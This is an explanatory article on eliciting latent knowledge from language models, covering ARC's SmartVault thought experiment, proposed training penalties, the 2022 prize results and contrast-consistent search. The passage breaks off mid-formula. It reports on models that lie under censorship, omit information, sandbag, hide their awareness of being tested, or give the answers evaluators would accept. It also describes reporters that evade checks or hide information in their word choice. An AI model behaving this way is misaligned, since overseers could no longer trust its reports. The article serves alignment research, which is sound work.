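# Practical strategies for eliciting latent knowledge from language models

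## What it means for a model to know more than it says

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows when its ordinary output omits or contradicts that information. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and uses internally, whether or not the model states it. An elicitation method is any procedure meant to bring that information out in a form people can read, though no known method is guaranteed to work.

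The problem comes from how people build these models. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in stages called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on, and the numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. How a layer transforms its input depends on its weights, which are numbers learned during training. An algorithm called gradient descent makes many small changes to the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned something general, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, and the activations come without labels, so a developer can have access to every number in a model and still be unable to tell what it knows.

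### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which uses sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs the building. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

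This can go wrong because people rate the predicted video rather than the diamond itself. Suppose the search considers a plan under which a thief gets in, fixes a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leaves with the stone. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate the plan highly. But the predictor could only get that video right by modeling what the thief would do to the camera, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its calculation.

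More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they would rather ask the predictor what is going on than depend on cameras. A sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that defeat any given set of sensors, and they don't want people stuck in an endless race between their sensors and their own security system's plans.

The reporter is the component that answers such questions. In the SmartVault, it is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares the part of the network that infers what is happening. It takes a question such as "Is the diamond in the room?" and replies in ordinary language. It needn't explain how the theft worked, since a "no" is enough for people to reject the plan.

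### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

Christiano and colleagues illustrate what a reporter might learn to do by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

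In the earlier plan with the thief, the ideal reporter, called the direct translator, converts the predictor's own variables into human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond inside the thief's pack, and answers "no". The bad reporter, called the human simulator, takes from the predictor only the footage so far, the actions and the predicted video, and computes what a person would conclude from them. A person would see a diamond on a pedestal, so it answers "yes".

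Now put the same question to both in easier situations:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No | Yes |
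| A thief tampers with the camera without a trace | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes | No |

The agreement on the checkable cases arises because people can check an answer when the evidence they have leads to the truth. In those cases, a good simulation of their reasoning also reaches the truth.

### Training on easy questions

The obvious first strategy, which the 2021 report uses as its baseline, is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones honestly. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens. It may sometimes attempt tampering, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People write down the right answers, and developers fine-tune the reporter on them. The hope is reasonable because the predictor already has an understanding of the situation, and translating it into words may well be the most natural way to answer.

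The difficulty is that training has no reason to prefer it. Let $D$ be the set of training questions, each with its situation, and let $h(x)$ be the human answer to item $x$. A reporter $r$ then has total loss

$$L(r)=\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(r(x),h(x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one item. If the human answers are all correct and the predictor has understood every training situation, the direct translator $T$ and the human simulator $S$ both give $h(x)$ on every item, so $L(T)=L(S)$. Which one comes out depends on whatever else steers training, such as the architecture, the starting weights and how easily gradient descent can reach each solution. Christiano and colleagues don't argue that the human simulator must win. Their complaint is that they have no argument that it loses. And if people make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator copies the mistakes while the direct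 translator does not, which gives the bad reporter the lower loss.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this reasoning in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgements. Even if every judgement in training is right, the model could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both fit the data equally well, and they give different answers only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer. More generally, if the evaluator is perfect during training but would err somewhere outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between all the agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent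 that performs optimally in training simulates the evaluator.

The paper's title is stronger than its main theorem. The theorem rules out certainty from feedback on behaviour alone, but it doesn't give the odds of training producing one solution rather than another. Real training favours some solutions in ways that people cannot yet predict well. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look at a model's internals. Christiano and colleagues went on to try both richer data and penalties on the reporter's computation as ways to choose between solutions that feedback on behaviour cannot distinguish.

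### When a model counts as knowing something

One might object that all of this rests on the word "know", which nobody can define for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition either. They work with informal tests instead. To show that a model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, a critic has to argue that:

- the model understands the question, for which it is enough that it can predict human answers to almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved;
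- its answer is unambiguously wrong;
- it knows that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

Their appendix specifies that, for this last test, some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation should be part of why the model achieves a low loss. The thief example easily passes, because a predictor that didn't track the tampering would have got the video wrong. The causal requirement matters a good deal in practice, because a clever enough analyst can often use a model's activations to recover information the model never uses. The tests are meant as strong evidence, not necessary conditions, and the final decision rests on human judgement.

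The report also restricts itself to "narrow" elicitation, meaning questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who saw what was happening. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies, but asking whether an object that an AI assembled from atoms counts as a strawberry does not. The restriction also excludes questions about miasma from people who blame it for the flu, if the AI they are asking models the disease in terms of viruses. The report sets these cases aside partly because there is little point in arguing over borderline questions while every proposal still fails on clear ones. Christiano and colleagues also think that narrow answers might be enough for safety, because something has already gone wrong if it is debatable whether people are alive and healthy.

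Their questions are about the outside world, not what the AI is trying to do. Later work on language models often includes questions about the model itself, such as whether it believes that someone is testing it.

### From the vault to language models

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Because people write many false things, the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the true one, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. Developers then fine-tune the model into an assistant, partly on people's ratings of its answers, but raters can reward only what looks right to them.

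When a language model answers questions, it acts as its own reporter. A direct translator would answer from the model's own picture of the situation, while a human simulator would say whatever the rater would conclude. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the suspected problem as internal features tracking the truth while outputs suit what the evaluator can currently observe. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were already worried that, as language models improved, it would become unclear whether they were using words to explain their beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

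Language models can also fail to report what they know for reasons that don't apply to the SmartVault. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose training makes them censor politically sensitive topics. These models often refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, or give false answers, but they occasionally answer similar questions correctly. The correct answers are good evidence that the models have the knowledge.

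### False beliefs, lies, omissions and missing capabilities

A wrong answer alone is not evidence that a model has hidden knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty, distinguishes between a model's statement $S$, its belief $B$ and the truth $T$.

A model has a false belief when what it believes, $B$, differs from the truth, $T$ ($B\neq T$). Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, refused to accept that the year was 2025 when a researcher tried it without an internet connection, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The model was already reporting its best guess, so honesty would not have corrected the error.

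A lie is a statement $S$ that differs from the speaker's belief $B$, made so that the listener will believe $S$. A Qwen3 model that can describe restrictions on Uyghur culture, but tells a user that the government has always protected that culture, at least appears to be lying, though it is harder to establish whether the model intends anything.

A model can omit what it knows without saying anything false. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released with the model, reported cases in which the model left out concerning information about the company. In these cases, according to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), testers planted search results about Anthropic disbanding a safety-relevant research team amid a scandal, and the user could not see those results.

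If a model lacks a capability, there is nothing to elicit. A model that knows no chemistry will get about a quarter of the questions right on a four-option chemistry test by guessing. A missing capability is easy to confuse with sandbagging, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define as a model concealing its true capabilities. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check that clinicians use to catch patients who feign impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores around chance, so someone who scores well below chance must be finding the right answers and avoiding them. But a score near chance doesn't rule out sandbagging, because the small models in that work, when instructed to underperform, favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option.

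Ren and colleagues measured lying by asking about the same fact twice over, once under a prompt that gives the model a motive to lie and once through several neutral questions, whose consistent answer they took as the belief. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were clearly more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so the two properties do come apart. The method has a blind spot, though. A model that gives the same falsehood under neutral questioning, as a censored model may, comes out as honest and mistaken. Proving what a model believes is hard even when researchers have deliberately trained it to deceive, as Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?*

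### Reading the gap from outside and from inside

Black-box methods use only a model's input and output text, while white-box methods read or change its activations or weights. The most common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from activations. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

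In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to measure how much three small open models knew beyond what they expressed. They asked each model roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. They scored the answers in two ways, with the model's output probabilities and with the probe. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe for every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

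No one had pressed these models to lie, and the right answer was in some sense there, so their failure to give it was neither a lie nor a case of missing information. The process that turns activations into text may simply have failed. This case is also weaker evidence of knowledge than the SmartVault. The probe had learned from labelled examples which patterns go with correct answers, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model relies on it.

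Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between what models register about being tested and what they say. In six open models, a probe separated test prompts from real users' conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge model found no sign that the model suspected a test in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts. The probe may be partly picking up differences in subject and style between test prompts and ordinary chats. But when the researchers pushed activations towards the "test" side during generation, three of the models voiced more suspicion, so that direction has at least some influence on what they say.

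Sometimes the gap is visible without access to activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding about two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted far less often. A simple question was enough to elicit the answer, although a question about testing may also give the idea to a model that hadn't considered it.

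## Proposals tested by counterexample on paper, 2021–2022

In its first search for a training method that would produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested ideas on paper, without running experiments. It used a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world where that training would produce a bad one.

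In the first round, the builder proposed the baseline of training on easy questions. The breaker replied with a scenario involving two different Bayes nets. The builder named the direct translator as the reporter that training should produce in that scenario, and the breaker countered that training might produce the human simulator instead. The builder can then ask for more detail, look for a contradiction in the scenario, or argue that training would find the good reporter. The breaker needs a new scenario if the builder wins that argument, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

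The breaker can describe any possible world, even an unlikely one. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be much messier than a Bayes net, with shortcuts and several kinds of reasoning mixed together. But they argue that some networks might plausibly reason like a Bayes net about some things, and that it would be strange for a strategy to work on messy networks and fail on this simpler case. Neither player has to write out every detail, much as a mathematician can leave a proof informal if someone could formalise it on demand.

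### Why one bad case was enough

ARC demands success in the worst case mainly because a method that relies on people being able to outsmart an AI could stop working soon after AI systems become better than people in important areas. There may then be little time to invent a replacement. The failure may also be hard to study in advance, because the weaker systems available for experiments don't show it.

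Working on paper is also faster, since researchers can try many strategies in the time it takes to implement one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works in the worst case might even be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because researchers can search for it with simplified examples instead of waiting for experimental results.

This rule throws out methods that might have worked, because a counterexample shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. The 2021 report describes two kinds of optimist who would accept less than a guarantee. Some expect honest answers to generalise from easy questions to hard ones in real networks, or expect researchers to be able to read what a model knows from its internals. Others think the problem will arise only for superintelligent systems, and that weaker systems, which people can still supervise, will help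 solve it first.

A footnote in the report offers some support for the optimists. In its deliberately simplified example, a method that works for Bayes nets with fewer than $10^9$ parameters might also work for a realistic network with up to $10^{12}$, because most of the realistic network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single unified model of the world. If so, a method that fails on paper could still be useful for years.

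How reassuring this is depends on whether people would notice when the method stopped working. If failures are visible, developers can start with an imperfect method and repair it. That plan is hard to apply to the human simulator, whose wrong answers look right to people.

### Better data

ARC first tried to change the training data so that imitating a human observer would no longer earn a perfect score.

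One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while a direct translator gets it right if the predictor detected the trick.

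The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on everything the operator can devise. It fails later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless.

So the builder tries to expand what people know. Under proposals such as debate and iterated amplification, AI systems help people with questions too hard for them to judge directly, roughly by splitting the work into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even under the generous assumption that these helpers are honest and do their best. Gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than any process that leaves people understanding the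 result. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily take much more compute to train. ARC wants a method that needs only a little more compute than the original system, so the helpers may run out of compute before people acquire the predictor's knowledge.

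Imitative generalization is a more speculative attempt to close this gap. It searches directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions:

1. Consider the possible changes that people could make to their own Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people, with AI help, would make after adopting a given change.
3. Search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

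A person who has adopted the winning change then operates the vault and labels the results. If this works, the person knows about the transistors and still knows what a diamond is.

The counterexample is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world, and the net that predicts best may use one that doesn't include "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted that ontology could forecast the video very well without knowing how to answer the question they care about. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving people the code that runs our universe and a program that turns it into video. People might work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects much faster than they could have discovered the code themselves, perhaps in a few years. But ARC wants a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any net, which is the original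 problem.

The obvious example of ontology mismatch is a predictor that represents the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the real problem would be so neat, and worried more about networks whose internal workings don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty ontology mismatch accounts for, and said it could be 50% or 5%.

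All of these strategies assume correct labels, because the human simulator gains an advantage by copying any mistakes. The report treats labelling errors as the more tractable problem. Trainers could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, have another AI point out how a label might be wrong, and discard or recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. Needing less data also helps, because if 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors.

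### Penalising complexity

If the data can't separate the two reporters, another option is to add a penalty to the training loss. Training then minimises

$$L(r)+\lambda R(r),$$

where $L(r)$ is the reporter's loss on the questions, $R(r)$ is a penalty that depends on how the reporter works, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels the two reporters tie on $L$, so the one with the smaller $R$ has the lower total. The builder's task is to find some $R$ that is always smaller for the translator.

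A natural proposal is to penalize complexity, because the human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how its parts relate, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Developers already use rough complexity penalties, such as weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero.

The problem is that the translator's size depends on the predictor's size, while the human simulator's does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the simulator takes a fixed $10^9$ bits and describing the translator takes 0.01 bits for every node in the predictor's Bayes net. For a net with $N$ nodes, the translator takes $0.01N$ bits, so the two descriptions are the same length when $N=10^{11}$.

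| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{10}$ | $10^8$ bits | $10^9$ bits | Translator |
| $10^{11}$ | $10^9$ bits | $10^9$ bits | Neither |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{10}$ bits | $10^9$ bits | Simulator |

Different numbers would move the crossover but not remove it, as long as the translator needs more resources as the predictor grows. Training a separate reporter for each question moves the crossover further out, because each translator then needs only a few concepts while each simulator still needs the entire human model. A large enough predictor still reaches the crossover.

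Christiano and colleagues work through a more precise version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or travel. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern for each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator can be simpler than the translator.

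The report says that translation may already be quite complex for existing models, but it doesn't estimate where the crossover would be, so it doesn't establish that real networks are past it.

### Penalising computation

A builder could penalise the time a reporter takes instead of its size. The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the video to answer even one question, while the direct translator might only have to look up what the predictor has already computed.

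A big predictor is a problem here as well. If it has $10^{13}$ nodes and almost any answer depends on many of them, the translator could take longer to read those nodes than the human simulator takes to imitate a person. The translator's one lasting advantage is that it reuses the predictor's inferences instead of starting again. This matters only if the training questions make the human simulator do hard inference. Decrypting a message is an extreme example, but the translator probably couldn't decrypt it either, so it wouldn't help to tell the two apart. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample much less conclusive than the ones before it, and left open the possibility of a clever dataset on which the honest policy is faster.

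A refinement takes account of where in the predictor's calculation a reporter gets its information. The predicted video comes at the end of that calculation. A reporter that needs the finished video to say where the diamond is looks suspicious, because the predictor must have worked out what happened to the diamond before producing the video. So the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the activations the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

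Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears long after the robber has gone. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because a person's answer depends on it.

The breaker then changes the order of events so that a very competent robber first tampers perfectly with the camera, then takes the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, that is enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in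 training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter that uses it will call the diamond safe even when the robber has hidden the theft by tampering with the camera.

### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with almost any predictor that represents those in the same way. This difference suggests adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers.

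A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising one particular predictor. Before answering each question, it quickly checks whether it is working with that predictor. If it is, it behaves like the human simulator; otherwise, it gives nonsense answers. The reporter then works with only one predictor, but it has to store a description of that predictor.

Whether this trick helps depends on how long the description is. An idealised case, continuing the invented numbers, has a predictor of $10^{12}$ nodes and therefore a translator of $10^{10}$ bits. Let $P$ be the number of bits needed to pick out this predictor from all the alternatives. A reporter's total is its own length plus the logarithmic penalty, both in bits. The plain human simulator fits nearly all the alternatives, so its total is about $10^9+P$. Memorising the predictor adds $P$ bits to its length and removes $P$ bits of penalty,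 so the total stays the same.

The translator can do better because each bit that specifies where a human concept sits in the predictor may also give information about the predictor itself, and so rule out alternatives. If every bit does this, the translator's penalty falls to $P-10^{10}$, and adding its length of $10^{10}$ gives a total of $P$. With $P=10^{11}$, this total is $10^9$ bits lower than the simulator's, even though the translator is ten times as long.

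The report's counterexample is a predictor with a huge number of nodes but a very short description. Suppose the $10^{12}$ nodes all follow a few short laws, as atoms do, so that $P$ is only $10^7$. The penalty can't fall below zero, so the translator's total is still at least $10^{10}$. The simulator's total is only about $1.01\times10^9$, so training favors the simulator.

This counterexample may be unrealistic, because a good predictor also has to know what the world contains, including people, and describing that takes a lot of information whatever the laws are. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty, because the human simulator captures the predictor's knowledge of people just as well as the translator does, but they say the question isn't completely settled. They also thought the penalty showed significant promise whenever the reporter is much less complex than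 the predictor, a case that seemed typical to them.

### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

The human simulator produces the most convincing answer it can about each situation separately, so people might catch it by checking its answers for inconsistencies. For example, it might report tampering in only one of two nearly identical situations, the one where tampering is visible.

Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example, in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory as a step towards corrupting the camera. People can notice the repeated access, but they don't know what it means.

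Given such a plan, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a genuine defence, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People would assign 1% to each and expect the diamond to look safe only about 2% of the time.

The human simulator takes the predictor's forecast of the video and explains it as a person would. When the diamond looks safe, a person thinks tampering and a genuine defence are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. Across all cases, the simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and both less than 1% of the time. If the two events were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is what independence predicts.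 So the simulator produces a negative correlation that doesn't exist in the predictor's own model, and a penalty could target it. The two events might not actually be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still exaggerate the correlation.

A more elaborate bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations of this kind, and adjust the answers to cancel them. The direction of each adjustment depends on where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal this, but a mid-sized model might reveal it with far less compute. In the report's example, the human net has size $N$, the mid-sized model $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, so even many runs of the mid-sized model take little compute compared with translating from the predictor.

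Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and there is good reason to hope it fails. The reporter answers each question without information about which other answers people will compare with it, and there are far too many possible comparisons to prepare for them all. In complexity theory, a weak checker can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because each prover's answers must be consistent with the other's, whatever the other was asked. Honesty might likewise be the easiest way for the reporter to stay consistent, if someone can find the right checks.

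### What ARC would have done in practice

The report includes an appendix on what its authors would do if they had a powerful AI and unrealistically little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. Even a few alarms deserve attention because a reporter that did well in training and then went wrong would most likely give the answer a person would have given, that everything looks fine. The argument fails if training rewards a reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

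This means no single penalty has to work every time, because one good reporter is enough if it detects the problem. A penalty that accidentally favours the human simulator does little harm if other reporters don't use it.

The combinations that the authors would try include:

- a penalty on downstream dependence, which they would implement by giving the reporter the random numbers behind the predictor's internal state and charging it for recomputing whatever it needs;
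- penalties on fitting many predictors, on complexity and on computation time, all together, with the first two weighted equally and the weight on time left adjustable;
- the same three penalties with imitative generalization, if anyone could get it to work.

They would add to each of these the strongest consistency checks they could find, and questions that are easy to answer for a reporter that knows what happened but laborious for one that has to fake its answers. They had no good method for devising either, so highly skilled labellers would have to invent them case by case.

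The training data would vary too. Some reporters would train on a small dataset assembled with extreme care, and others on data assembled less cautiously to make things harder for a bad reporter. The labels would come from different people, who might make different mistakes. Labellers would use debate and similar techniques as far as possible to improve their understanding. Some data would be held back from the predictor so that it couldn't reliably predict what the human evaluators could notice.

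They thought it plausible that all this would work for ontology mismatch and other straightforward cases, but forecast that it would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models containing learned optimizers, which run their own search or training process while the model computes an answer. A predictor might, for example, train a small special-purpose model to simulate how some objects interact. The reporter would then have to elicit the inner model's latent knowledge too. The easiest way to do well in training might be to fit an inner reporter that says what people would say, which recreates the original problem for the inner model. They were pessimistic about solving this case without further research.

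### The 2022 prize

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, posted at the end of December 2021, replied to several early proposals from other people. Some relied on extra sensors or experiments that might reveal tampering after the fact, and others on the hope that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering.

In January 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between \$5,000 and \$50,000 for a training strategy that survived every known counterexample, even if a new one could defeat it. Entrants had to assume that the predictor could be enormous yet have a short description, that people's likely beliefs could become predictable before the truth did, and that successful tampering could leave no trace that any later experiment would reveal.

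The Alignment Research Center also told entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that they would need to penalize how the model works internally. Friedl and colleagues' 2026 theorem about feedback on behaviour supports this view.

The first round of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people shared \$70,000, and Sam Marks received the largest award, \$20,000. The contest received 197 proposals in total. *ELK prize results* reported 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. Nobody received the \$50,000 ARC had offered for an especially promising new idea, and most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered.

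The largest group of winners tried to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022) proposes letting the predictor make forecasts only from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out what the predictor knows about hidden events, so the forecasts should get worse. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its choice of words, or in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Restricting the form of the answers and checking them for consistency makes such a code much harder to use, but in tampering cases many details always remain open, including whether there was any tampering.

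Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might put up a fake screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until eventually the screen goes up between two frames of video. Hardly anything about the theft has changed at that point, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer as before, while the human simulator jumps from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's activations. This measure fails if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, because inserting a single "not" would change the activations only slightly but greatly change the meaning.

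Several entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter can see. If the reporter chooses what to read, it can choose whatever reveals people's future beliefs with the least computation, as in the counterexample to the downstream penalty. If the designers fix a small set of activations in advance, those activations may not contain what an honest reporter needs. A related idea was to compress the predictor's state until it could still answer questions but no longer reproduce the video. However, an excellent way to compress the state is to work out what people would believe and keep only that. Alignment Research Center was unsure whether any reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computation.

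Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's state until the reporter gave a different answer, rerunning the later parts of the calculation, and asking people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A bad reporter could check one part of the predictor for signs of interference. When it found them, it would switch from simulating an ordinary observer to simulating a person answering the hypothetical question.

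Another group of winners suggested growing the predictor in small steps and updating the reporter at each one. They hoped, as many machine-learning researchers do, that a model that starts out honest will stay honest because each update is small. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of representing the world. Even if the predictor relies on the new representation only slightly at first, a translator must learn an entirely new mapping for it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier.

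These bad reporters are stranger than the original human simulator, and the breaker had to assume more to defend them. ARC gave prizes to strategies whose counterexamples needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and at most an honourable mention to those that failed without one. For example, some entrants suggested rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video doesn't. This fails without a new assumption, because a reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

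It's hard to say what this means for real training. Gradient descent might well produce a reporter that roughly imitates human judgement, but it seems much less likely to produce one that detects interference with its predictor and decodes a hypothetical question from it. Nobody tested either possibility in the contest, and ARC's rules didn't require the breaker to show that a bad reporter was likely.

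### The odds, and what followed

In December 2021, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the authors' whole picture of the problem. The report's introduction was more hopeful, with significant progress expected by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

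The contest produced no strategy that ARC couldn't break. In November 2022, ARC announced a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, and described this as an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. The new direction grew out of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, the idea that the 2021 authors had found most exciting but also "pretty vague". LessWrong's index of writing on eliciting latent knowledge still listed the problem as open in January 2025, and a series of posts that spring discussed obstacles in ARC's agenda.

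None of this refutes the 50% estimate, which was about whether a solution exists at all. Each year without one is still some evidence against it. The 25% estimate is harder to score. ARC's picture of the problem did change within the year because ARC took up a new approach, but whether that counts as major progress depends on what the approach achieves. The introduction's forecast was too optimistic. By the end of 2022, no one had found a worst-case solution or proved that one was impossible.

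## Searching activations for answers that obey logic

ARC wanted a guarantee, but other researchers were willing to test methods on existing language models without one. The best-known early result is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

Burns and colleagues avoided human labels because people make mistakes, and they avoided the model's own answers because a model trained on human text tends to repeat what people say. Instead, they relied on the logical rule that the answer to a question can't be both "yes" and "no". They expected few other features inside a model to follow this rule. The 2021 consistency penalty rested on a similar hope, but CCS checks only this one rule.

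### How contrast-consistent search works

Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and a language model whose weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Write each question out twice, followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. The two versions, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair.
2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract from each "Yes" activation the average over all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for the "No" versions.
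4. Train a probe that turns each of these normalised activations into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the version is true. Call the two numbers $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$.
5. Average $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The two versions in a pair end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. Subtracting the averages should remove the difference in wording and leave the difference in truth.

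Training then lowers this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

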